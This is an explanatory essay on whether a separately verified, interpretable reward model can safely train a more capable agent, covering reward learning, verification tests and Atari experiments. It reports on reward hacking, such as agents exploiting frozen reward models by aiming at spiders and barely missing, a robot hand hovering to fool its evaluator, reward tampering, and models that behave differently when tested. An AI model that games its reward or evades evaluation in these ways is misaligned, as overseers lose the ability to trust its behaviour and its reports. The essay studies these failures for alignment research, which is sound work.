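# Can a separately verified, interpretable reward model be trusted to train a far more capable agent?

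## The claim and what verification would have to show

Reward modelling is a way to train an AI agent when nobody can specify exactly what it should do. People judge examples of behaviour, a program called the reward model learns from those judgements to score new behaviour, and the agent learns to act in ways that score highly. Companies that build chatbots use this method, which they call reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend, also propose using it to govern systems much more capable than the people who train them.

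The proposal makes three claims about the *reward model*, the program that does the scoring. It is small compared with the agent. It is *interpretable*, meaning that a person can say which features of a situation raise or lower the score, and by how much. And people have verified that its scores match human values. If all of this holds, people can check one modest part instead of a whole agent whose workings nobody can follow. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) write in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that this separation lets people split trust in the reward model from trust in the agent's behaviour. The reward model could supply rewards during the agent's training, or score the plans an agent considers before acting, as in an architecture that the computer scientist Yann LeCun has proposed.

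The three claims are independent. A one-line formula can be easy to read and still reward the wrong thing, and a very large network can match people's judgments on every test even though no one understands how it works internally.

### Agent, policy, reward and value

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses a thermostat to introduce the parts of reinforcement learning. The *agent* is whatever chooses the actions, here a controller that can switch a heater on or off. Its *policy* is its rule for choosing, such as turning the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise. The *reward function* gives each situation a number, here 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. A controller that learns by reinforcement starts by switching the heater at random, and over many trials it shifts towards the actions that have led to more reward.

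It is easy to mix up the reward function with the *value function*, which estimates how much reward is still to come:

V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here s is the current situation, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive moments, E is the average over what might happen, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. A room at 60°F with the heater running earns a reward of 0 but has a high value, because it will soon be warm. A room at 71°F with a broken heater on a winter night earns 1 but has a low value. Value depends on what the agent will do next, so an estimate of it goes out of date as the agent learns and its policy changes. The proposal is therefore about rewards, because people could check a reward function in advance and then leave it alone.

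In typical language model training, the policy is the model, the situation is the user's prompt, the action is an entire answer, and the reward is one number for that answer.

The household wants to be comfortable, and comfort depends on draughts, damp, the heating bill and who is asleep as well as on temperature. The *true reward* is what people actually want scored. The thermostat's rule about two degrees is a *proxy reward*, a stand-in that is easy to compute. This proxy is tolerable for heating, but nobody has written even a tolerable rule for "a helpful and honest answer", so developers learn a proxy from data.

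### Learning the score from comparisons

Suppose the household looks at temperature records from two evenings and says which was better. People find such comparisons easier than giving marks out of ten, and often make them more reliably. The standard way to turn many comparisons into a score is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every item i has a hidden score rᵢ, and that the probability of a judge preferring i to j is

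P(i preferred to j) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

If one evening scores 2 and the other 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives a 73 per cent chance that a judge picks the higher-scoring evening. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the recorded choices more probable, by reducing the loss −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) computed for each pair. When the scores are one point apart, the loss is about 0.31 if the model ranks the pair as the judge did and about 1.31 if it reverses the order.

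A reward model trained on comparisons predicts which of two outcomes will be preferred using only the difference between their scores. Scores of 102 and 101 fit the data exactly as well as 2 and 1, so a single score has no meaning on its own, and the comparisons don't establish a score above which an outcome is acceptable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, concludes that a reward model is a proxy and that its developers should judge it by its accuracy on held-out comparisons, its calibration (whether predictions made with 73 per cent confidence are right about 73 per cent of the time) and the behaviour it leads to.

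The strength of a preference can also be lost at this stage. According to Lambert, developers most often keep only its direction. A slightly stuffy evening and one with a kitchen fire are then recorded the same way, each as the rejected half of a pair. Wide agreement among judges can restore some of the difference if enough of them see similar pairs. Meta included preference strength when training Llama 2, but dropped it for Llama 3 after the benefit shrank with scale.

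For language models the reward model usually has the form

r = w·h + b.

A large network processes the prompt and the answer and ends with a long list of numbers, its hidden state h. The reward model multiplies each number by a weight from the list w, sums the results and adds a constant b, which cancels in any comparison. Engineers call this last step a linear head. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) analyzes Skywork-Reward, a public reward model in which h has 4,096 entries and the network that produces it has about eight billion parameters.

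A reward model may be called "small" because its head is small or because the whole model is. *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), an essay in favour of the approach, uses the first sense when it describes the reward model as often a small network or a single linear layer on top of the main model. Anyone can print out the head's 4,096 weights, but they multiply h, the output of eight billion other parameters, and they explain very little unless we know what the entries of h stand for. Other reward models are small as a whole. Pan (2025), in *Tiny Reward Models*, reports that models with 400 million parameters rival ones more than 175 times larger at predicting preferences about reasoning and safety. That is a striking result for cost, but 400 million parameters are still too many for a person to read.

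A separate reward head does seem useful. Every language model also defines an implicit score without one, but *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* starts from the finding that these implicit scores tend to generalise worse than those of a dedicated head, especially on inputs unlike the training data. The two kinds of model can share the same data, loss and underlying network.

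### Tested, inspected or proved

*Verification* means producing evidence that a reward function has a stated property over a stated set of situations. The evidence may come from tests, inspection of the reward model's internals, or a proof, so "verified" can mean very different degrees of assurance. Leike and colleagues imagined developers giving a third party a "safety certificate", which might be a score on a secret test suite, evidence about a model's interpretability, or a formal proof that a computer can check.

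Developers usually test a reward model by holding back some human comparisons and counting how often the model agrees with them. This gives an error rate only for situations like those in the test. Nadaf ran Skywork-Reward and a second public model, ArmoRM, on a curated set of preference pairs, where they scored 93.5 and 94.2 per cent. In a further probe, Skywork-Reward gave lower scores to answers that sounded confident, while ArmoRM gave them higher scores. That probe had only two pairs, so the finding is weak. But two models can get nearly the same test score and still disagree about something that an agent could exploit.

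Inspection looks at how the score is produced. Because the head is linear, the score is exactly the sum of contributions from each block of the network, which Nadaf computed. The final block of layer 32 was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of every 200 pairs, in both models and on each of the three qualities tabulated: helpfulness, safety and correctness. Nadaf also swapped a block's activity between the preferred and the rejected answer and measured how far the score moved. On a helpfulness pair, the block with the largest contribution (5.6 units) had almost no effect when swapped, while a block in the first layer moved the score by 30. Over all 64 blocks, the rank correlation between contribution and effect averaged −0.256 for Skywork-Reward and −0.027 for ArmoRM, where 1 would mean that the two orderings agree. These averages rest on three pairs per model, so the exact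 values deserve little weight. Nadaf's explanation is that large networks are redundant, so parallel paths compensate when a late block is removed. An exact breakdown of a score may therefore be a poor guide to what would change it, and interpretability in the sense needed here includes knowing what would change it.

Other researchers try to make the hidden state itself readable. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a reward model with an extra network, a sparse autoencoder, that rewrites h as a combination of a few features from a much larger set. The score can then be traced to those few features, each meant to represent one recognisable thing. Whether each feature does so must be tested separately.

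A proof covers every situation in a stated set, including those nobody looked at. We can prove that the thermostat's rule never rewards a reading of 90°F, but we can't prove from the rule that the household will be comfortable, because comfort doesn't appear in it. Size is also a problem for learned reward models. In 2018, Leike and colleagues noted that researchers had formally verified properties of networks with over a million parameters, a few hundred times smaller than Pan's tiny ones. They also noted that a proof needs a specification. If the specification is a learned model of what people want, the proof is only as useful as that model is accurate.

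### Four requirements

Some good reward function exists. Leike and colleagues give a trivial construction that takes the set of all acceptable courses of behaviour and rewards the agent if and only if what it has done so far belongs to the set. The difficulty is in showing that a particular reward model is good enough, and that training on it has the intended result. A verification that justified trust in the finished agent would have to establish four things.

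1. **The reward ranks outcomes as the chosen people's values do.** Somebody has to do the choosing. One member of the household feels the cold and another pays the bill, and Leike and colleagues deliberately set aside the question of whose preferences should count. Where outcomes are uncertain the ranking has to extend to gambles as well, since an agent that maximises average reward will trade a small chance of a fire against many pleasant evenings at whatever rate the scores imply.

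2. **It does so in every situation the agent can bring about, including those it finds by search.** Machine-learning models usually give meaningful predictions only on inputs like those they trained on, and any departure from these is a *distribution shift*. Search makes for a particularly nasty kind. An agent looking for high reward doesn't stumble on new situations at random; it selects them for their scores, and a situation may score highly because it is good or because the reward model is wrong about it. A room held at exactly 70°F by a gas stove burning behind sealed windows earns the thermostat full marks. Leike and colleagues thought the exploitation of such errors possibly the greatest weakness of reward modelling.

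3. **The reward model's inputs still stand for the facts they stood for when people checked it.** The thermostat's rule applies to a sensor reading. Put a lamp next to the sensor and the reading stays at 70 while the room freezes, with the rule itself untouched. When an agent arranges this, it is a case of *reward tampering*, a term that also covers interference with the human feedback or with the computer code that does the scoring. Leike and colleagues considered the examples known in 2018 somewhat contrived. A quieter version can arise with a linear head that sits on the agent's own network. If the network goes on training, the entries of h can come to mean something else while w remains exactly as the checkers left it.

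4. **The agent trained on it comes to pursue what it rewards.** A controller that trains only in winter can earn full reward with the rule "heater on at night", and will go on heating the house in July. The reward function was right throughout, and no inspection of it would have turned up the fault, which is in the policy. When an agent competently pursues such a wrong goal in new situations, researchers speak of *goal misgeneralisation*. Leike and colleagues use a broader term, the "reward-result gap", for any difference between the reward an agent received and the reward it appears to be maximising. Among the causes they list are too little exploration and training that stalls early.

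### What a far more capable agent changes

A thermostat that can only flip an on/off switch can bring about a narrow range of situations, and a patient person could check most of them. An agent with the same reward function that can order equipment, rewire the house and persuade the occupants to move out can bring about more situations than anyone could list, but the verification still covers only the ones originally checked. Leike and colleagues compare a single robot arm with an agent that has a web browser to make the same point, that the more an agent can affect, the more ways its objective can be wrong.

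They expected higher performance to make surprising, unintended behaviour more likely, though they allowed that a more competent agent might also be better at avoiding unsafe states. They were also concerned about unfamiliar inputs, because many neural networks extrapolate linearly beyond their training data, so the estimated reward for extreme inputs can tend towards plus or minus infinity. An agent that seeks high scores and can produce extreme inputs could exploit this. Even *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* concedes that a reward model may have weaknesses that an agent with much greater representational power could find by optimising directly against it, and adds that current systems typically have such a gap in power.

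Restricting the agent to situations that the checkers imagined would exclude good plans that people would not have thought of, and finding such plans is much of the reason to build a more capable agent. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played a move, now famous as Move 37, that no human would have recommended and that turned the game in its favour. Leike and colleagues count telling such moves from the exploitation of a loophole among the hard parts of the problem. In both cases the checkers see an unfamiliar plan with a high score.

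## Atari agents trained against a frozen reward model

In 2018 a research agenda by Leike and colleagues at DeepMind set out the case for trusting a separate reward model. The same year, DeepMind researchers took part in an experiment that shows how such trust can fail. For nine Atari video games, the researchers took reward models that had already trained one agent successfully and used them, unchanged, to train another.

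### What to achieve and how to achieve it

In the agenda, the reward model learns *what* to achieve, and the policy separately learns *how* to achieve it. Leike and colleagues expected this separation to help developers diagnose misbehavior, because they could check whether the reward model was wrong or the policy failed to do what the reward model scored highly. Developers could also plug a more capable agent into the same set-up once one was available. And if they understood and trusted the reward model, they would know what the agent was trying to accomplish.

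The argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that a machine can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. Leike and colleagues reason that most people manage to learn what others want, and that machine learning has worked for other fuzzy concepts, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs, when there were enough labelled examples. Without this assumption there is no reason to expect the reward model's scores to match human values. The second is that, for many tasks, people can evaluate an outcome more easily than they can produce the behaviour that leads to it. People could then train an agent to do things they can't do themselves, if necessary with earlier agents helping them judge (recursive reward modelling). The second assumption also gives some reason to hope that a reward model will be easier to interpret and debug than a policy.

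"Sufficiently high accuracy" does not specify which situations the reward model must judge accurately. Later in the agenda, Leike and colleagues ask for a reward model that is accurate even in situations the agent has never visited, but concede that it is unclear how to get one in a principled way.

### Learning to score nine games

Atari games suit this question because each has a score. Researchers can hide the score from the agent, train it with a reward model instead, and then use the score as the true reward to check how well the reward model worked. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) had already shown that this method could work. Human judges compared one- or two-second video clips while the agent was learning. They taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour.

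In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) added recordings of an expert player, which their agent began by imitating. The agent then trained for 500 rounds. In each round, it played 100,000 steps and learned from the current reward model's scores. A judge compared randomly chosen pairs of 25-step clips (about 1.7 seconds each) from that play, and the reward model trained again on all the comparisons collected so far. The full schedule had 6,800 comparisons, which covered at most 340,000 of the agent's 50 million steps.

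The reward model was an image-processing network that received the last four frames of the game, with the on-screen score blacked out. Judging by the layer sizes Ibarz and colleagues list, it had at most a few hundred thousand parameters. That made it a small model, but still far too big for a person to read.

In most of the experiments, the judge was a program that preferred whichever clip had earned more points. This removes human error and disagreement about values, leaving the errors that a reward model makes when it generalises from a few thousand comparisons.

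With only about 1,000 comparisons, the agents beat pure imitation of the human expert in seven of the nine games, and they outplayed the expert in Pong and Enduro. Agents trained on the real game score sometimes did much better. In Hero they averaged 106,000 points, compared with 35,000 for the reward-model agents, and in Seaquest they averaged 12,400, compared with 500. In Private Eye they did worse, averaging 42,500 points to the reward-model agents' 52,000. The comparison favors the agents trained on the real score, since they had access to the true reward throughout training.

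Ibarz and colleagues tested how closely the learned reward followed the true one. After training, they fixed the agent and the reward model and plotted the two rewards against each other, summed over intervals of 25 and of 1,000 steps. A perfect reward model would put every point on a straight line. They published scatterplots without correlation coefficients, so the match can only be described roughly. Over 1,000 steps, Leike and colleagues call the match good in Beamrider, Hero and Q\*bert, and poor in Private Eye, Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge. Ibarz and colleagues also count Enduro as good.

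Some of the poor matches came from human judges. In Breakout and Pong, the judges cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so an agent could gain reward by missing the ball and taking an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down deaths, which the game doesn't penalise, and the agent became passive. The simulated judge did better in that game.

Other difficulties come from using comparisons at all. In games where points are rare, such as Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, many pairs of clips contain no points, so the judge can only call a tie. These comparisons also record only which clip the judge preferred, so a win by one point counts the same as a win by 90.

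### The same reward model with a new agent

The scatterplots test a reward model on the play of the agent that trained alongside it. Leike and colleagues cite them as an example of how developers could measure whether a reward function fits its task. Ibarz and colleagues also ran a harsher test. For each game, they froze the reward model from their most successful run, so that no further comparisons could change it. They then trained a new agent on it from scratch for 50 million steps and compared the new agent's game score with the scores from the original training. These reward models must have come from runs with the simulated judge, because each game had only one run with human judges and the researchers could not have picked the best of several.

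The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, even though it had a finished reward model from its first step and the original had to learn from a half-trained one. In the training curves for these three games, which show one run each, the predicted reward climbs while the real score plummets.

Ibarz and colleagues show the exploits in videos. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of such cases, describes them and credits Jan Leike as its source. In Hero, where the player shoots spiders, the reward model gave points for actions that looked as if they would hit a spider, and the new agent learned to perform such actions and barely miss. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent learned a move that seems to lead to grabbing a key, and in Private Eye, one that seems to lead to catching a suspect.

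Ibarz and colleagues trace the problem to timing. The learned reward matches the true reward less closely over short stretches than over long ones, and an agent can exploit a reward that arrives slightly too early. This could happen because the judge compares whole clips. If the judge prefers a clip in which a spider dies, the reward model still has to infer which of the clip's 25 steps deserved the credit. If the original agent usually hit what it aimed at, a reward model that rewarded aiming would still get nearly every comparison right, and its total over 1,000 steps would still follow the real score. The new agent could then collect the reward by aiming without hitting.

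The usual checks wouldn't have singled out these three games. Besides the scatterplots, Ibarz and colleagues compared each reward model's training loss with the lowest loss that the share of ties in its data allowed. For the seven games where they or Leike and colleagues describe both results:

| Game | Match with game score over 1,000 steps | Training loss | New agent on the frozen model |
|---|---|---|---|
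| Hero | good | 50–100% above the minimum | much worse |
| Montezuma's Revenge | poor, better with the simulated judge | near the minimum | much worse |
| Private Eye | poor | near the minimum | much worse |
| Breakout | poor | near the minimum | no collapse reported |
| Beamrider | good | near the minimum | no collapse reported |
| Q\*bert | good | 50–100% above the minimum | no collapse reported |
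| Enduro | good | over 4 times the minimum | no collapse reported |

The loss is a poor guide here. Two of the three exploited reward models had nearly the lowest loss possible, probably because most of their data were ties, which are easy to predict. The Enduro model had by far the worst loss but still trained a good driver. Points in Enduro build up continuously with the car's speed, so the simulated judge kept choosing between nearly identical clips. The reward model did not learn to predict those choices, but it learned to recognise crashes, and that was enough. The scatterplots are a somewhat better guide, since two of the three models with poor matches failed when frozen, but a developer who relied on them would have approved the Hero model, which also failed.

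A reward function doesn't have to keep changing. Agents learn well from a game's own score, which is calculated the same way throughout training. I think a defender of the proposal could fairly say that the Hero model hadn't been verified, and that a proper verification would have included near misses. But someone has to think of the near misses. Here the new agent found them, and it wasn't especially capable. As far as Ibarz and colleagues describe it, it was the same kind of learner starting again. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, point out that a very good learning algorithm may exploit a slight error in an intricate way that a poorer algorithm would never find.

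### Why continued feedback conflicts with verifying once

Christiano and colleagues had seen a similar failure a year earlier, in a variant of their experiment where they collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, which led to extremely long, repetitive volleys. They concluded that people need to give feedback while the agent learns. Narrow data could explain this result, because the reward model was trained only on comparisons of a beginner's play. The frozen models of 2018 were trained on comparisons from an entire successful run, so that explanation doesn't apply to them.

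Both groups recommend online feedback, in which the judge keeps comparing clips while the agent learns. If the agent starts to collect reward for near misses, clips of them soon appear among the pairs, the judge prefers clips with real hits, and the next round of training lowers the predicted reward for near misses. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when they froze the feedback. With online feedback, they saw the real score drop only temporarily as the predicted reward rose, especially when they added labelling mistakes.

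Online feedback changes the reward model during training, which makes it hard to verify the model first and train the agent afterwards. In the Atari experiments, the reward model changed after every one of the 500 rounds, and a safety certificate for the model of round 100 doesn't apply to the model of round 101. The final model can be certified, but the agent spent nearly all of its training on earlier ones, and the frozen test shows that a final model may be unfit to train another agent. The agenda includes both certificates and online feedback, and Leike and colleagues always meant the reward model and the agent to train together. The frozen test is therefore a fair test of approving a reward model and then using it to train a stronger agent, but not of their method.

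Online feedback also has limits. It comes only after the agent has acted. A few thousand wasted steps do no harm in an Atari game, but Leike and colleagues note that some real outcomes are so harmful that an agent has to learn to avoid them without ever causing them. Judges can also correct only what they can see. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand, from the 2017 work, that was supposed to grasp an object. It learned instead to hover between the object and the camera, so that the human evaluator thought it had succeeded. More feedback from the same camera angle would have reinforced this behavior.

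### Later tests of frozen reward models

The Atari results come from small networks and simple games, and later researchers have looked at whether the failure is more general. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes reward models trained on an expert's play in small grid worlds, using the true reward directly instead of comparisons. Inspection suggested that one of these models had learned something quite different from the true reward. An agent trained on it still performed well, even after the researchers added a second goal that distorted the model's scores. They also described an environment in which the same model would lead the agent to an object that destroys the goal, for a true reward of zero. A successful retraining can therefore be luck, and in this case inspection pointed to a problem that didn't show in the agent's performance.

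McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) focused on the frozen test in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. In one experiment, using a simulated two-legged runner called HalfCheetah, they varied how long the original agent practised while the reward model was learning, up to 8 million steps, and kept the number of comparisons the same. For each setting they trained ten reward models, then five new agents on each. More practice made the original agents better and the new agents worse. They hypothesise that a skilled agent supplies comparisons mostly between good runs, so the reward model learns little about how to get from bad running to good, which a new agent has to do first. The true reward in HalfCheetah is close to a simple weighted sum, so a complicated goal can't explain the new agents' worse results.

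Their other experiment uses a world small enough to inspect completely. An agent moves between two rooms and earns reward for staying in the inner one. The original agents rarely entered the outer room, so the reward model had few comparisons to learn from there, and single networks wrongly gave some of that room's squares high scores. New agents trained on a single network performed erratically, and many ended up with almost no true reward. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five networks, these errors shrank and every new agent did at least as well as the original one. Averaging barely affected the original agents, so watching them would not have revealed the problem. In a world this small, people could also find the errors by printing the score of every square, but Atari has far too many possible screens for that.

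Ibarz and colleagues used a single network, so averaging might have helped in Hero too. But McKinney and colleagues warn that what works at small scale may not work at a larger one, and they did not clearly see the harmful effect of longer practice in their own grid worlds.

They also argue that if a reward model can guide the agent it was trained alongside but can't train a new one, the method has really learned a policy rather than a reward function, with the reward model as a useful aid. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, a theoretical paper, similarly suggests that learned rewards are perhaps best viewed as "auxiliaries to policy learning". If so, verifying the reward model separately from the policy gains very little, because developers would have to check the policy anyway.

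For language models, the evidence favours repeated correction. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied training in rounds, where developers retrain the reward model on new feedback and then optimise the policy again. Overoptimisation means pursuing the proxy reward past the point where the true reward starts to fall. On AlpacaFarm, a controlled benchmark, it tended to decrease from round to round as the reward models came closer to the true preferences. The choice of starting policy for each round mattered, and with some choices training often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. Working in rounds at least gives checkers a fixed reward model to examine before each round of training, but they would have to repeat the examination every time and cover behaviour that the next policy hasn't shown yet.

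## Reward functions that can be certified by a finite test or a proof

The Atari reward models failed in situations that the researchers hadn't sampled for their checks. For some reward functions, a guarantee can cover both sampled and unsampled situations. If the function has a simple enough form, the answers to a short list of questions can prove that any agent that maximises it will act as people want throughout a given environment. For some programs, engineers can prove a property directly, without the questions. How much either kind of guarantee can be trusted depends on the assumptions the tester had to make.

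### Exact alignment in one environment

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, looked for the equivalent of a driving test: a few questions that a person could put to any robot to find out whether it shares that person's values. They call a robot's policy π′ ε-aligned in an environment if, for every situation s it could start from,

V\*(s) − V^π′(s) ≤ ε.

Here V\*(s) is the most total reward, under the human's reward function, that any policy could collect from s, and V^π′(s) is the total that the robot's policy collects. The difference is the robot's regret. Alignment is exact when ε is zero, which means the robot always does as well as the best possible policy. The definition applies to one environment at a time, with a fixed set of situations, actions and consequences.

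Two assumptions make a short test possible. One is that the robot is rational, meaning that it has some reward function R′ of its own and always picks actions that maximise it. The robot is then exactly aligned if every policy that is optimal for R′ is also optimal for the human's R, even if the two functions differ. If we apply the test to a reward model before training, though, assuming rationality means assuming the last of the four requirements, that the agent comes to pursue what the reward model rewards.

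The other assumption is that both reward functions are weighted sums of the same features:

R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …

The list φ(s) describes the situation in numbers, and the list w gives each number a weight. Brown and colleagues point out that the features can be the outputs of a neural network, in which case this is the linear head of a language reward model, with φ in place of the hidden state h. But the human's values would have to be a weighted sum of those same outputs, and nobody knows their own weights for the 4,096 entries of Skywork-Reward's hidden state. (Whether human values fit a weighted sum at all is a further question.)

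### How a question rules out weights

Suppose that in some situation the human's best action, a, leads over time to feature totals Φ(a), and a worse action, b, leads to Φ(b). The robot agrees with the human's choice if

w′·(Φ(a) − Φ(b)) > 0,

where w′ is the robot's list of weights. With two features, every possible pair of weights is a point on a plane, and this inequality cuts the plane in two along a straight line through the origin. Weights on one side pass and weights on the other fail. With more features the line becomes a flat surface, and mathematicians call each side a half-space. Each question rules out one half-space, and several questions together leave a wedge of acceptable weights.

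In a simple example, a human gives progress a weight of +1 and damage a weight of −2, and a tester offers the robot two jobs, each of which it can accept or refuse. Refusing a job scores 0. The first job brings 3 units of progress and 1 of damage, so the human scores it 3 − 2 = +1 and accepts. The second brings 1 unit of each, which scores −1, so the human refuses. A robot that gives the same two answers must have a positive weight on progress, and we can scale its weights so that this one is +1, because scaling doesn't change its choices. The first answer then requires a damage weight above −3 and the second requires one below −1, so a robot with any damage weight between those two values passes the test.

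| Job | Human (damage −2) | Robot with −2.8 | Robot with −1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 progress, 1 damage (in the test) | +1, accepts | +0.2, accepts | +1.8, accepts |
| 1 progress, 1 damage (in the test) | −1, refuses | −1.8, refuses | −0.2, refuses |
| 5 progress, 2 damage | +1, accepts | −0.6, refuses | +2.6, accepts |
| 3 progress, 2 damage | −1, refuses | −2.6, refuses | +0.6, accepts |

The robots with −2.8 and −1.2 both pass the test, but the first then refuses a job worth doing and the second accepts a job that does more harm than good. Adding the last two jobs to the test would narrow the passing range to between −2.5 and −1.5, but any finite list of jobs on which the human has a clear preference leaves some range around −2.

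This is consistent with the theory. If the two test jobs are the only ones the environment ever offers, both robots are exactly aligned in it. An agent that becomes capable of larger jobs has moved into a different environment, where the old certificate no longer applies.

The test can't check the robot's weight on a feature that its questions never vary. Suppose some jobs also expose people's private data, but neither test job does. The difference in that feature is then zero in both questions, so the robot's weight on it is multiplied by zero. A robot that values exposure at +1,000 passes as easily as one that values it at −1,000. The full method of Brown and colleagues would catch a wrong weight if the environment contained a choice that affected private data, because they write an inequality for every situation and every inferior action. But if φ omits the feature, the method can't test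 for it, because every inequality is written in terms of φ.

Brown and colleagues use strict inequalities (greater than zero, not equal to it) for a related reason. A robot whose weights are all zero is indifferent between all actions, so any behaviour counts as optimal for it, including the human's. Ng and Russell had earlier described the set of reward functions consistent with a given policy, which always includes the all-zero function. The strict inequalities exclude such ties, and Brown and colleagues prove that every list of weights in the remaining region gives exact alignment.

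### What the tester must already know

To write down all the inequalities, the tester has to know the human's weights and work out the best policy under those weights. A linear program then discards the redundant inequalities. The tester has to do this only once per environment, and the same short test works for any number of robots. Knowing the best policy in advance is awkward to require when the agent is meant to find plans that people wouldn't.

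The number of questions depends on what the tester can ask. If the tester can see the robot's reward weights, one query is enough. If the tester can only ask for the reward of particular situations, a reward with k features takes at most k questions, because the rewards of k suitable situations determine the weights through linear equations. A tester who can only ask which of two courses of events the robot prefers can still test the reward function, and random comparisons shrink the range of weights consistent with the answers exponentially fast.

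Brown and colleagues prove that a tester who can only watch the robot act cannot establish exact alignment from any finite number of observed actions. A robot that flips a coin between a right and a wrong action has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten tests, and adding more tests never brings that chance to zero. This is a good argument for a separate reward model, whose weights or scores developers can query directly. However, the exact test requires a human who can write down their own reward function, and that person could give the function to the agent and skip the reward learning.

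### From grids to driving

Brown and colleagues tried the tests in small grid worlds. In one, the reward is +50 for a green goal square, −1 for each white square and −50 for each water square. Two preference questions are enough to certify any rational robot in this world. One checks that the robot would rather finish at the goal than wander over white squares, and the other checks that it would rather cross white squares than water.

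On random grids, reading the weights and asking for preferences both identified misaligned robots perfectly, as the theorem guarantees. The researchers also tried three heuristic tests for robots that reveal only their actions. The first checks the robot's actions in "critical" situations, where the best action is much better than the average one. It needed more questions as the grids grew, even when the reward function stayed equally simple. The second, borrowed from research on teaching machines by example, checks actions along the routes that would best teach a learner the reward function, and it was nearly perfect. The third checks actions in the situations that produce the non-redundant inequalities. It needed few questions but passed more misaligned robots.

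The approximate test is for people who can't write down their values. In a driving simulator, an algorithm showed a simulated human pairs of trajectories, recorded which one it preferred, and built a test from the answers. To avoid failing robots that were only slightly off, the researchers dropped questions where the estimated difference in value between the trajectories was less than ε. A candidate reward function counted as aligned if it agreed with the simulated human's hidden reward function on a pool of more than a thousand questions generated in the same way, again leaving out the close calls. By that standard, the best tests classified every candidate correctly, and one of them used only six of the 100 questions the simulated human had answered. The experiment therefore showed that a short test could predict the result of a longer one, but it didn't check whether either test predicts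 how a car would drive.

The result was weaker with real people. In a pilot study where the researchers supplied the preferences, accuracy peaked at 72 per cent on a set of candidates that they had tried to balance between aligned and misaligned. They labelled a candidate aligned if the best trajectory it produced looked reasonable. They call this procedure "unjustified" because it leaves out situations that a reasonable policy would hardly ever reach. Those situations matter most if a stronger agent will be searching for high reward.

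### When two environments are enough

Brown and colleagues also prove that two specially built environments can certify a robot for infinitely many others. This result relies on gambles and doesn't need weighted sums.

Suppose the human's reward is rescaled so that the worst state scores 0 and the best scores 1, and another state scores 0.6. In the first environment, a robot in this state can either stay there or take a gamble that leads to the best state with probability 0.55 and otherwise to the worst. The human would stay. In the second environment, the probability is 0.65, and the human would gamble. If the robot makes the same choices, its own rescaled reward for the state must lie between 0.55 and 0.65. The tester sets up such a gamble in every state except the best and the worst, with a probability just below the human's score in the first environment and just above it in the second,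 and looks at the robot's whole policy in each.

The proof then uses the fact that if two reward functions differ by no more than ε(1 − γ)/2 in every state, a robot that maximises one loses at most ε of total reward as measured by the other. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, limiting the loss to 1 (out of a possible total of 100) requires every state's reward to be right to within 0.005. The requirement is strict because a small error can recur at every step.

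This repairs the weakness in the damage example. New actions and new consequences don't invalidate the certificate, as long as they lead to states that were on the list. The assumptions are severe, though:

- The tester knows the human's reward for every state and can build any environment, including one in which the robot may end up in the worst state of all.
- The robot is rational, is not indifferent between all states, and treats the test environments as it would treat any other.
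- The list of states is complete, so the robot can't bring about one that nobody scored.

The count of two queries is also a little misleading, because each query returns an entire policy. In a world with a million states, two queries return about two million answers.

### Evidence that fits several reward functions

A quantity is *identifiable* if enough evidence of the available kind would single out one value for it. The damage weight in the example is not identifiable from the two test jobs, because asking about them repeatedly would never narrow its range of −3 to −1. Only a different job can do that. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) say in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that most sources of data for reward learning don't determine the reward function uniquely, even in unlimited supply, and that many learning methods are highly sensitive to their assumptions about how people's choices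 reflect their preferences.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every weight changes no decision, and the weights can change in many other ways without breaking exact alignment in one environment. The ambiguity is a problem when two reward functions match on everything in the evidence but differ on something the agent will later be able to do.

Testing is even less reliable when a model responds to being tested, whether deliberately or by accident. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies behavioural tests of language models, in which evaluators see only a model's inputs and outputs. It uses the term *normative indistinguishability* for cases where two hypotheses about what a model is disposed to do predict exactly the same test results. The main theorem assumes that the test is finite, that the model can respond to cues that accompany testing, and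 that at least two hypotheses match on everything tested but differ elsewhere. Under these assumptions, no test result can tell those hypotheses apart. The third assumption already contains most of this conclusion, so the more interesting question is how easily that assumption is met.

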